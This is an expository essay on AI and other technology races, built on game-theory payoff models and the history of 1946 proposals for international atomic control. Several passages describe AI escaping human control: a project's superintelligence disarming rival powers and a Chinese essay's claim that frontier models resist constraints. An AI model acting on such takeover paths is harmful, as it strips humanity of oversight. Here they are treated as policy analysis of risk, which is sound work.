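# Global institutions to prevent technology races, and how to design a world constitution

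## What a technology race is and what kinds of institution could stop one

A technology race is a contest between states or companies to be first with a technology that they expect to decide who will be rich or powerful. When the technology is dangerous, the race gives them a reason to hurry when they ought to be careful. Since the first atomic bombs, some scientists, lawyers and politicians have argued that only a stronger global institution can stop such a race, and some have drafted world constitutions. The debate today is mostly about artificial intelligence. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the belief has taken hold in the United States that the country is already racing China to build AI that outperforms people. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme to build such AI first,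 modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort behind the atomic bomb.

### The security dilemma and the race dynamic

This worry builds on an older idea, the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The political scientist Jervis (1978) illustrated it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* with the British and German navies before the First World War. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop other countries' trade and cut them off from their colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British became afraid in turn. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas "no naval victory could bring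 us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis thinks Grey was half right. The German navy was an anti-British instrument, but the British tended to forget, as the Germans did not, that Britain could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel. Some of the hostility was therefore real, as it usually is, so this isn't a pure case of two peaceful states frightening each other.

Agreeing to stop a race is hard, Jervis argues, because no authority above states can make and enforce law. A government that holds back risks that its rival won't. Even a rival that is content today may get new leaders or change its mind, and no government can bind its successors. This possibility of later change creates a commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides prefer fails because one side cannot be sure the other will keep it.

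A race dynamic occurs when each side speeds up and accepts more risk because it fears the other will succeed first. Ordinary competition is different, even when fierce. The second carmaker to release an electric model still sells cars, a carmaker that skimps on brakes faces lawsuits, and the government sets safety rules for both. When great powers race to develop a dangerous technology, the winner may take nearly everything, an accident may hurt everyone, and no regulator has authority over them.

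Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a small model of this in 2016, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could build the technology without precautions. Each team also picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster. More safety slows a team down, so a team that lowers its *s* is more likely to win, and this gives its rivals a reason to lower theirs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that once AI companies have all done this, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but they have less safety than any of them wanted.

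People seem to behave somewhat like this, at least in games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which players chose between safe and unsafe development, and the unsafe choice offered speed and a chance to catch up. Players who had fallen behind leaned more towards the unsafe choice. Players also reacted to what their opponent had just done, so appetite for risk alone doesn't explain the results. Games are very different from government decisions, but the American debate over the hydrogen bomb is a suggestive comparison. Advocates of a crash programme warned, in a passage Jervis quotes, that if the Russians got the weapon first "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Opponents of the programme thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive even a Russian lead. Each camp's view of how bad it would be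 to come second largely determined whether it wanted to race.

Technology races are not inevitable. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have modelled two firms that advance under a shared risk of disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that low risk sustains perpetual racing, high risk rules it out, and hidden capabilities make it harder to hold a slower pace. Advocates of racing usually picture a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject that picture in *Against racing to AGI* because they think racing also endangers the racer and provokes the opponent. If they are right, an institution meant to stop a race mostly has to reassure governments, but if they are wrong, it must be able to punish governments that race.

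Mistaken fear can start a race just as justified fear can. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, "at any rate in public". They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, as they concede. They also argue that China may feel it has to join a race if enough Americans insist that there is one, and this holds whether or not China has a secret programme.

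### The technology at issue

A transformative technology is one that could change the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. The term is adapted from "transformative AI", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) traces to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 used the agricultural and industrial revolutions as the benchmark.

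Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, but definitions differ on how well it must do that work. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets the threshold at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues use the level of the most competent people instead. The difference would matter in drafting a treaty, because a clause that takes effect "when AGI arrives" could apply years earlier under the first definition than under the second.

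Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost every cognitive task. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the scale with a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and needs perhaps a tenth of the time.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research and so makes technological progress much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, argues for expecting one by comparing growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The research effort that AI systems could supply, which depends on how many can run and how well they work, grows about 25-fold a year on recent trends. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI's share is small. Once AI's share rivals the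 human share, total effort grows at roughly AI's rate, and Forethought expects a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

Many things could slow an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues point out that even fully automated research still needs experiments, chips and electricity, and that growth that looks explosive often flattens into an S-shaped curve. Some economists use the term more narrowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) finds that this extreme is harder to reach than recent models suggest, because the time each cycle takes, from better AI to better research to better AI again, would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Ord also finds that growth could be faster than exponential without ever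 becoming infinite.

Even a tenfold speed-up in technological progress would be enough to outpace diplomacy. Forethought imagines the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. In that version, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. At that pace, a treaty that took ten years to negotiate would come into force after a century's worth of new technology.

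A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the rest of the world. Nobody knows whether AI could confer one. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find and destroy a rival's missile submarines, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts, and others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. But a government that only suspects such an advantage is possible will still believe that coming second would be an almost unlimited loss, and this belief drove the hydrogen bomb's advocates.

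### From hotlines to world government

In 1903 the British army considered building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. In a memorandum that Jervis quotes, W. G. Nicholson wrote that either country would gain by building alone, but that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. He favoured building, and never mentioned the case in which neither side built.

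A global institution is one way to make that missing case possible. The options range from very light to very heavy, and any with a standing organisation can be called a "world body".

| Institution | What it does | What governments give up | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and hotlines | Officials exchange warnings and explain what they are doing | A little secrecy | Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 |
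| Treaty with inspection | Governments accept limits and admit inspectors | The forbidden activity, and more secrecy | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
| Licensing agency | A standing body decides who may carry on a risky activity, and how | The last word on who may proceed | International Seabed Authority, for mining the deep ocean floor |
| Joint project | Several governments own and oversee a single development programme | Separate national programmes | Intelsat, for communications satellites, 1964 |
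| Federal world government | A central authority makes and enforces law on common matters; states keep the rest | The right to refuse | None; national federations are the model |

Most of these institutions have a proposed AI counterpart. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and leave today's safe applications alone. Such a treaty depends on verification, the means by which members check that others comply. A licensing agency for AI would probably require permission to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold and counted in operations (FLOP). For a joint project, Forethought cites Intelsat as proof that governments can build a strategically important technology together. But the Soviet Union stayed outside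 Intelsat throughout the Cold War, so the example shows that allies can cooperate this way, not that rivals can, which is harder.

Every row of the table except the last describes global governance, in which states make the rules and ultimately decide whether to obey them. World government means a single authority whose law binds all states and people and which can enforce that law. Immanuel Kant made nearly the same distinction in 1795, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts. He contrasted a federation of free states that "does not aim to acquire any power like that of a state" with an international state that would grow until it included all the peoples of the earth. He held that reason pointed to the international state, but he settled for the federation in the world as it was. He also feared that one power ruling over all the others would become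 "a soulless despotism".

The idea of a world government has come back whenever a new weapon or a great war made the existing order look unsafe. Tennyson imagined a "Parliament of man" in a poem that Harry Truman, the US president who oversaw the founding of the United Nations, carried in his wallet. In 1901, H. G. Wells predicted a world state under Anglo-American leadership, and many other visions of world government also relied on empire. After Hiroshima the idea briefly became a mass movement, with world federalist groups recruiting members in many countries. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, and a committee at the University of Chicago published a draft world constitution in 1948. The Cold War stalled these efforts. Writers on AI revived the idea in the twenty-first century, and Rendall and colleagues observe that many current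 proposals for AI resemble earlier ones for nuclear weapons.

AI could also create a world government by accident, a possibility that Kant's readers did not have to consider. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), an unfinished note, describes how this could happen. Whoever governs the first AGI project decides what the AGI will obey. If an intelligence explosion then turns AGI into superintelligence before anyone steps in, the project could automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army and disarm every other power. It would then be a world government in practice, without anyone having voted for it. This depends on the explosion being fast, long and confined to one project, and the note acknowledges that it is unknown whether it would be.

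A single world authority could be established by consent, where governments or peoples accept it through a procedure that allowed them to refuse, or by one state's dominance, where the others obey because resistance is hopeless. The two can overlap. A joint project run by a group of democracies would rest on its members' consent but could still dominate everyone else, which is why Forethought wants outsiders to receive large benefits and believable promises that their sovereignty is safe. Jean-Jacques Rousseau doubted that consent was possible at all. Commenting in 1756 on a plan for a European league, he wrote that "No Federation could ever be established except by a revolution".

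### What a constitution adds to a treaty

A treaty is a promise between governments. Each government carries it out at home through its own officials and can usually withdraw after giving notice; the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. A constitution creates governing bodies, such as an assembly, an executive and a court. It gives them powers over people as well as states, limits those powers, and sets out how it can be amended.

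The American states tried something close to both kinds of institution within a decade. Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone, and the states often failed to pay. Alexander Hamilton, arguing for a new constitution in 1787, thought the underlying problem was that Congress made laws for states instead of individuals. A court can fine or imprison a person who breaks the law, but the only remedy against a disobedient state is force, which means war. The Constitution that took effect in 1789 let the federal government tax people and try them in its own courts. For AI, a treaty would oblige the American or Chinese government to stop a company from training a forbidden model. Under a world constitution, an international court could order the company to stop and try its managers if they refused.

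Because of that power, a constitution also needs limits that an ordinary treaty can do without. Members can ignore a treaty body that oversteps, since they have kept their own police and armies. People who live under a government that can arrest them need enforceable rights and independent judges.

Treaties and constitutions also differ in how they can be changed. An amendment to a treaty normally binds only the states that accept it, whereas an amendment to a constitution also binds those who voted against it. For that reason, most constitutions require a supermajority, a share of votes above one half, such as two thirds. The smallest share of votes that can stop a decision is called the blocking share. The Articles of Confederation required all thirteen states to agree to an amendment, so any one of them could block it. The US Constitution requires three quarters of the states to agree,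 so thirteen of today's fifty states can block an amendment. A rule that is too strict makes lock-in more likely, meaning an event after which some feature of society is very unlikely to change. Under a world constitution, there would be no outside country to show that things could be done differently.

Some existing texts have features of both a treaty and a constitution. The Charter of the United Nations is a treaty, but it creates a Security Council whose decisions bind all members. Amendments also bind every member once two thirds of them, including the Council's five permanent members, have ratified. But the United Nations cannot tax anyone, and its orders reach people almost entirely through their own governments.

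## Working out whether the major powers gain from an agreement

A government has no reason to accept limits on a powerful technology, by treaty or by constitution, unless it expects to do better under them than in a race. That depends on its judgements about who would win, how likely a race is to end in disaster, how bad losing would be, and how easily the other side could cheat. An example with invented numbers shows how these judgements combine and which of them decide whether a government gains from an agreement.

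### An illustrative example

Two powers, Blue and Green, can each race towards a transformative technology or develop it slowly. Both governments score dominating the world at 100, a shared outcome in which neither dominates at 60, and either a catastrophe or domination by the other side at 0.

If both powers race, the risk of catastrophe is 40 per cent. Each wins half of the remaining cases, so each expects 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30. If both hold back, the risk is 5 per cent and each expects 0.95 × 60 = 57. If only one races, the risk is 20 per cent, because it has less need to hurry, and it wins nine times out of ten when catastrophe is avoided. It expects 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72, while the power that held back expects 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8.

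| | Green holds back | Green races |
|---|---|---|
| Blue holds back | 57 each | Blue 8, Green 72 |
| Blue races | Blue 72, Green 8 | 30 each |

A bargain exists here, because both powers prefer the 57 they each get if both hold back to the 30 they each get if both race. But whatever Green does, Blue does better by racing. It gets 72 instead of 57 if Green holds back, and 30 instead of 8 if Green races. The same is true of Green. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and without some further arrangement both powers race and end up with 30.

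Inspection could be that arrangement. Suppose inspectors catch a secret racer with probability *d*, and the other side then starts racing too. The secret racer gets 30 if caught and 72 if not, so its expected payoff is 72 − 42*d*. This falls below the 57 it would get by complying once *d* reaches about 36 per cent. Inspection would therefore still deter cheating if it missed six cases in ten, because a country that cheats gains only 15 points if it succeeds and loses 27 if it is caught.

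That result depends on detection putting the two sides back on an equal footing, and a cheat whom inspectors find late may keep its head start. If it would win the resumed race 70 per cent of the time, it expects 42 instead of 30, and inspectors have to catch half of all cheats. At 90 per cent they have to catch 83 per cent, and at 95 per cent even certain detection deters nobody. So inspectors need to be early at least as much as they need to be thorough. (How they might manage it is a matter for the section on checking compliance.)

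Restraint can also hold without inspectors if racing alone is dangerous enough. A power that races alone with a catastrophe risk of *r* expects 90 × (1 − *r*), which is less than the 57 it expects if both hold back once *r* exceeds about 37 per cent. Neither power then wants to race alone, although each still wants to race if the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a coordination game or a trust dilemma. Restraint is stable if each side trusts the other enough, and the trust needed falls as the risk rises. If the risk is 40 per cent whether one power races or both do, Blue should hold back only if it is at least 89 per cent sure that Green will. If the risk is 60 per cent, Blue needs to be only 43 per cent sure.

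Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, and that verification could therefore be "far from perfect" and still work. In their illustration, cooperation is worth 10 to each side, a mutual race 1, racing alone 2, and holding back alone 0. A government should then cooperate if it thinks the chance that the other will is more than about 11 per cent. Their reasoning is sound, but the figure is low because they assume that cooperation is worth ten times as much as a mutual race. In the Blue and Green example it is worth only about twice as much, so each government needs to be far more confident that the other will cooperate.

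### How bad a catastrophe is

The example scores a catastrophe as no worse than domination by the other side. Most people would think extinction much worse, but Katzke and Futerman point out that a state that cares above all about its own survival might see the two as equal. They imagine an American government close to building a superintelligence. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. Such a government goes ahead, even though it is risking everyone's lives.

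The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view. Before the first atomic test, some scientists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton later said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. Someone who agrees with Compton should score a catastrophe far below 0. If it scores minus 200 and the risks are the original ones, mutual restraint is worth 47 to each side and racing alone is worth 32, so neither side gains by cheating. If Green races, Blue does better to stay out (minus 32) than to join in (minus 50), because joining in raises the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 40 per cent.

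This disagreement is about values, so better evidence about AI would not settle it. Two governments could agree on how likely each outcome is and still disagree about whether to race.

### What published models add

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, gives an exact condition for when a race is a prisoner's dilemma. The country that builds AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. If either country accelerates by neglecting safety, both lose *c*. A country that goes slowly while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of coming first, which is less than a half. A country that accelerates against a slow rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than the loss, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger,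 it is a coordination game, and going slowly together is stable.

With *A* = 100, *B* = 0 and *x* = 0.1, the dividing line is a cost of 40. The same payoffs determine how much trust a country needs. It should go slowly only if its confidence that the other will do so is at least the gain divided by the cost, which is 80 per cent at a cost of 50 and 50 per cent at a cost of 80.

In the RAND model, one country always builds AGI and takes the prize, even if both go slowly. Cooperation makes the race safer, but the countries cannot agree to share the result. If sharing is possible, and governments prefer it to an even chance of dominance (as Blue and Green do), the case for a bargain is stronger than the model implies.

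Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose repeatedly, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. Until it arrives, both benefit from ordinary progress. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever cheats. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, this threat works as long as slow, steady progress is better for them than a permanent race. When AGI is likely to arrive soon, the threat matters less relative to the prize. The model holds the chance of arrival constant over time, so it doesn't show what happens as AGI approaches. Still, it suggests that governments will find an agreement easier to keep if they make it early. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

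The race model introduced in the previous section assumes that the teams will race and predicts only how careful each will be. In the original version, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Blue and Green have an enmity of 1. Capabilities vary between 0 and *µ*, so when *µ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

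Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its better chance of winning raises its expected payoff by *se*/*µ* per unit of safety cut. The greater risk of disaster if it does win lowers that payoff by 1/*n* per unit, where *n* is the number of teams. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1, the chance is 50 per cent. With five teams, it would be 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between two teams would reduce the chance to zero, which is a reason to pursue diplomacy even when it produces no treaty.

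More information usually makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Inspectors can help keep an agreement going by revealing how close the two sides are, but if it collapses, that information will make the race that follows more dangerous.

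### Unequal powers and promises that expire

Real powers are seldom evenly matched. Suppose Blue would win a mutual race 80 per cent of the time. At a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 48 to Blue and the agreement is worth 57, so Blue prefers the agreement. At a 10 per cent risk, racing is worth 72, so Blue refuses. Blue prefers the agreement only when the risk is above about 29 per cent. A leader who is confident of winning and thinks the risk is low will therefore refuse an agreement that a more worried leader of the same country would sign.

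Both sides can be overconfident at once. If each gives itself an 80 per cent chance of winning and puts the risk at 25 per cent, each expects a payoff of 60 from racing and both refuse an agreement, though they can't both be right about their chances. This could easily happen with AI. Rendall and colleagues observe that governments can count missiles and planes but can measure an AI system's abilities only imprecisely, so two sides may honestly disagree about who is ahead.

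Even when Blue refuses an equal split, both powers may still prefer an unequal one to a race. Suppose they divided the shared outcome 80 to 40 instead of 60 to 60. With the 5 per cent risk, Blue would expect 76 and Green 38. Both would do worse in a race at 10 per cent risk, where Blue would expect 72 and Green 18. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 article by James Fearon, makes the general argument about wars. Fighting is costly, so there is normally some division that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason Fearon gives for why they sometimes fail to agree on it is that governments have private information about their strength and a reason to exaggerate it. Another is the commitment problem.

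In a technology race, the commitment problem arises in at least two ways. First, Green may catch up under an agreement and could then demand a larger share. Green's present government can't prevent this, so Blue may prefer to race while it still has a lead. Second, if Blue gains a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could make it honour a promise to share, so Green has little reason to stand aside in return for that promise.

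Katzke and Futerman doubt that any promise between states could outweigh a threat to their survival. They rely on verification, which doesn't change the payoffs but lets each side see that the other is complying. Verification deals with secret cheating, but it does much less about a balance of power that shifts while everyone complies. To handle such shifts, the powers would need a way to revise the division of benefits or to keep the most dangerous capabilities out of any one government's control. Rendall and colleagues mention a hope that AGI itself could enable countries to make binding commitments, but governments would have to reach an agreement before they had AGI.

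### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing in essays published in 2024. He expects superintelligence to give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and wants democracies to have it before an authoritarian state does. He says a treaty seems "fanciful". He argues that once both governments take AGI seriously enough to worry about its safety, they will also realise that economic and military predominance is at stake and that a delay of months could leave them permanently behind. He also argues that an agreement would not last, because either government could easily break out of it. Aschenbrenner thinks racing could make the technology safer, too. A country with a "healthy lead" could use part of it to work on ensuring that its AI pursues the goals its designers intend, and could then negotiate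 an international safety regime from a position of strength.

President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration has cited the danger of falling behind as a reason not to regulate. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wants "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Hunter Ash, whom the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes at length, argues that the comparison between superintelligence and nuclear weapons fails. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, which makes deterrence possible. Ash says that building superintelligence is the same action as firing it, so a country that keeps a treaty has nothing to retaliate with if the other side cheats. On this view, a country should race unless it thinks the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

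These arguments have some force. In terms of the example, Aschenbrenner thinks that Blue is likely to win and that its lead will reduce the risk. If Blue has an 80 per cent chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, Blue is right to refuse an equal bargain. Critics mostly dispute one of those two numbers, or the value of 100 assigned to winning.

How much a lead adds to the leader's safety depends on whether the leader would use it to slow down. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced its pursuit of "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. The lead may also be small. Zhou Li argues in *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026) that the gap between Chinese and American frontier models keeps narrowing, and cites a ranking of 189 models in which Kimi K3, from the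 Chinese company Moonshot AI, came fourth. The ranking omits models that American companies haven't released, so the true gap may be wider. But a leader only a few months ahead would have little time for safety work.

A race could also start a war. Katzke and Futerman think an American project could avoid a serious risk of war only in one of three situations. The first is that China hasn't noticed how important superintelligence is, but then America would have no reason to race. The second is that the project stays secret, but it would need enormous data centres, and even the Manhattan Project leaked. The third is that China thinks it could win, but then the race would be close and the safety margin would disappear. Chinese spying adds to the difficulty, because success would let China keep up and failure would give it more reason to attack.

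Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a government would start a war over AI. They think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless activity. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan. Military AI could also leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Nobody can reliably estimate the risk of war, but for the confident Blue, which expects 72 from racing, an added 21 per cent chance of a ruinous war would be enough to make the agreement better.

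Katzke and Futerman's most important reply is that the prize and the risk are linked. If AI improves gradually, rivals can see what is coming and keep up, so nobody gains a decisive advantage. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, which leaves very little time to develop ways of controlling the system. An advocate of racing who assumes a huge prize and a small risk is therefore making assumptions that are hard to reconcile. If progress is gradual, racing is safer but also less rewarding. In the original example, a lone racer stops gaining once dominance is worth less than about 79. In an essay for the RAND volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon raises doubts about a disarming advantage, which also suggest that the prize may be smaller.

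An AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it an advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect. Citizens therefore have a good reason to score dominance below 100, but a president who expects to control the AI may not.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* answers Ash with a threshold. Let *W* be how good it is to win, and *D* how bad it is if everyone loses control. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes, so a country gains by building it alone only if the risk of everyone losing control is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50 per cent if losing control is as bad as winning is good, and 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad. The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose to the other side. One reader objected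 that winning might be as good as losing control is bad, and that a leader who hoped superintelligence would cure ageing could value winning very highly.

The post is right that fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the worse it is to lose, the surer each side must be of the other before it holds back. So Ash hasn't shown that a race is inevitable, but the fear of a secret cheat remains a good argument for demanding strong evidence of compliance. (Some analysts would rather deter cheats by threatening to sabotage their projects, a proposal that belongs with the choice of how much authority to transfer.)

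If a full agreement is out of reach, a smaller one might still help. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But as racing becomes safer, a confident leader has less reason to stop. It would still be odd to keep the race dangerous on purpose, but governments that make AI safer may also need stricter inspection.

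### How Washington and Beijing see the risk

Leaders will act on what they believe about these numbers, and neither government has published an estimate. The American position has shifted. In September 2026 Trump played down calls for a slowdown. In November, after meeting Xi Jinping, he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said superintelligence "may be too super" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The remark suggests some unease, but we can infer little from it about what he would give up.

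The most striking statement from China so far appeared the same month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also writes that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals people don't expect and might even threaten human survival, and that no single country can manage such risks alone. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

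However, the warning about survival takes up one sentence of a long essay. Much of the rest is about deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries. The essay blames unnamed countries for damaging trust between the great powers by repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. It does not ask anyone to slow down. Its recommendations, which *Qiushi*'s website also published separately as *Working Together to Build a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), include safety red lines and keeping AI under human control at all times. They also include giving industry room to experiment and starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. As jacquesthibs notes, some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy.

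Writers in other Chinese publications disagree about how worried to be. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an opinion piece from February, says it is better to "slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety, and that the countries with the most advanced AI have the greatest duty to prevent reckless development. In *What We Need More as AI Grows Stronger* (2026), a set of essays in the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao*, Yang Jianlei argues that AI is a tool without a will of its own. Yang thinks that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement, and that China should move from following other countries to leading them. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that worry American researchers.

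jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, even though some of their leaders talk openly about AI that improves itself. If the Chinese government thinks the same way, it will see less to gain from winning a race and less to fear from taking part in one. An American proposal focused on extinction might then persuade it less than one about export controls and how to divide the benefits.

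## What past and present attempts at international control show

We need the historical record to learn when governments actually make agreements, because payoff tables can show only when they would gain from one. The closest precedent for AI is the attempt in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes it as a rare moment when influential people in the only state with the technology seriously considered giving up its monopoly.

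### The attempt of 1946

Scientists raised the idea before anyone had a working bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiations. Bohr came away thinking he had made an impression on Roosevelt, who mostly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk. That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. (The Soviet Union took five.)

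After Hiroshima the idea quickly moved into official policy. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to create a UN Atomic Energy Commission. In January the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson. Its consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and working with the administrator David Lilienthal, had produced a detailed plan by March.

The consultants in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* considered inspection first and concluded that it could not work alone. They reasoned that producing atomic power and producing bombs involve much the same work, so if nations may do that work and merely promise not to make bombs, their rivals have to trust their intentions. Inspectors would need to know as much as the people they inspected, because they could not look for a device whose principle they did not know. A single uranium-separation plant would need about 300 inspectors,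 who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that able people would take such a dreary job and expected Americans to find the prying as obnoxious as anyone else would.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material, instead of national governments. Nations could still have power stations under licence. This would make inspection much easier, because a separation plant run by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if the scheme collapsed, no country would be left alone with the means to build a bomb.

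The plan had weaknesses. It relied on "denaturing", mixing another isotope into nuclear fuel to make it hard to use in a weapon. As soon as the plan became public, other scientists rightly objected that the method was too speculative to depend on. The consultants also left open whether the United States would destroy its existing bombs or hand them to the UN. Zaidi and Dafoe think the consultants were vague on purpose, because their supporters disagreed about it.

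Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and changed it. He returned mining and refining to private industry and made punishment central. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for swift and certain penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto enforcement, and Baruch did not want the veto to protect a country that broke its promise. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the punishments could have included atomic attack, though Baruch named no penalty in the speech and left the severity to the negotiators.

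The order of steps in Baruch's plan was probably a bigger obstacle than the veto. The United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of its stock only once the whole system of control was working. But one of the Authority's first tasks would have been to survey the world's uranium and thorium, which would have shown the Americans what the Soviet Union had. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn Soviet secrets, give up little, and then leave. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time, saying that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its scientific progress and its ore supplies, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue.

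Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Every country would renounce atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. According to OSTI's *International Control*, governments would consider how to make sure that everyone complied only after that. Each country would punish violators under its own law, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have to disarm first and trust the others. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* and thought it was meant to distract attention from inspection.

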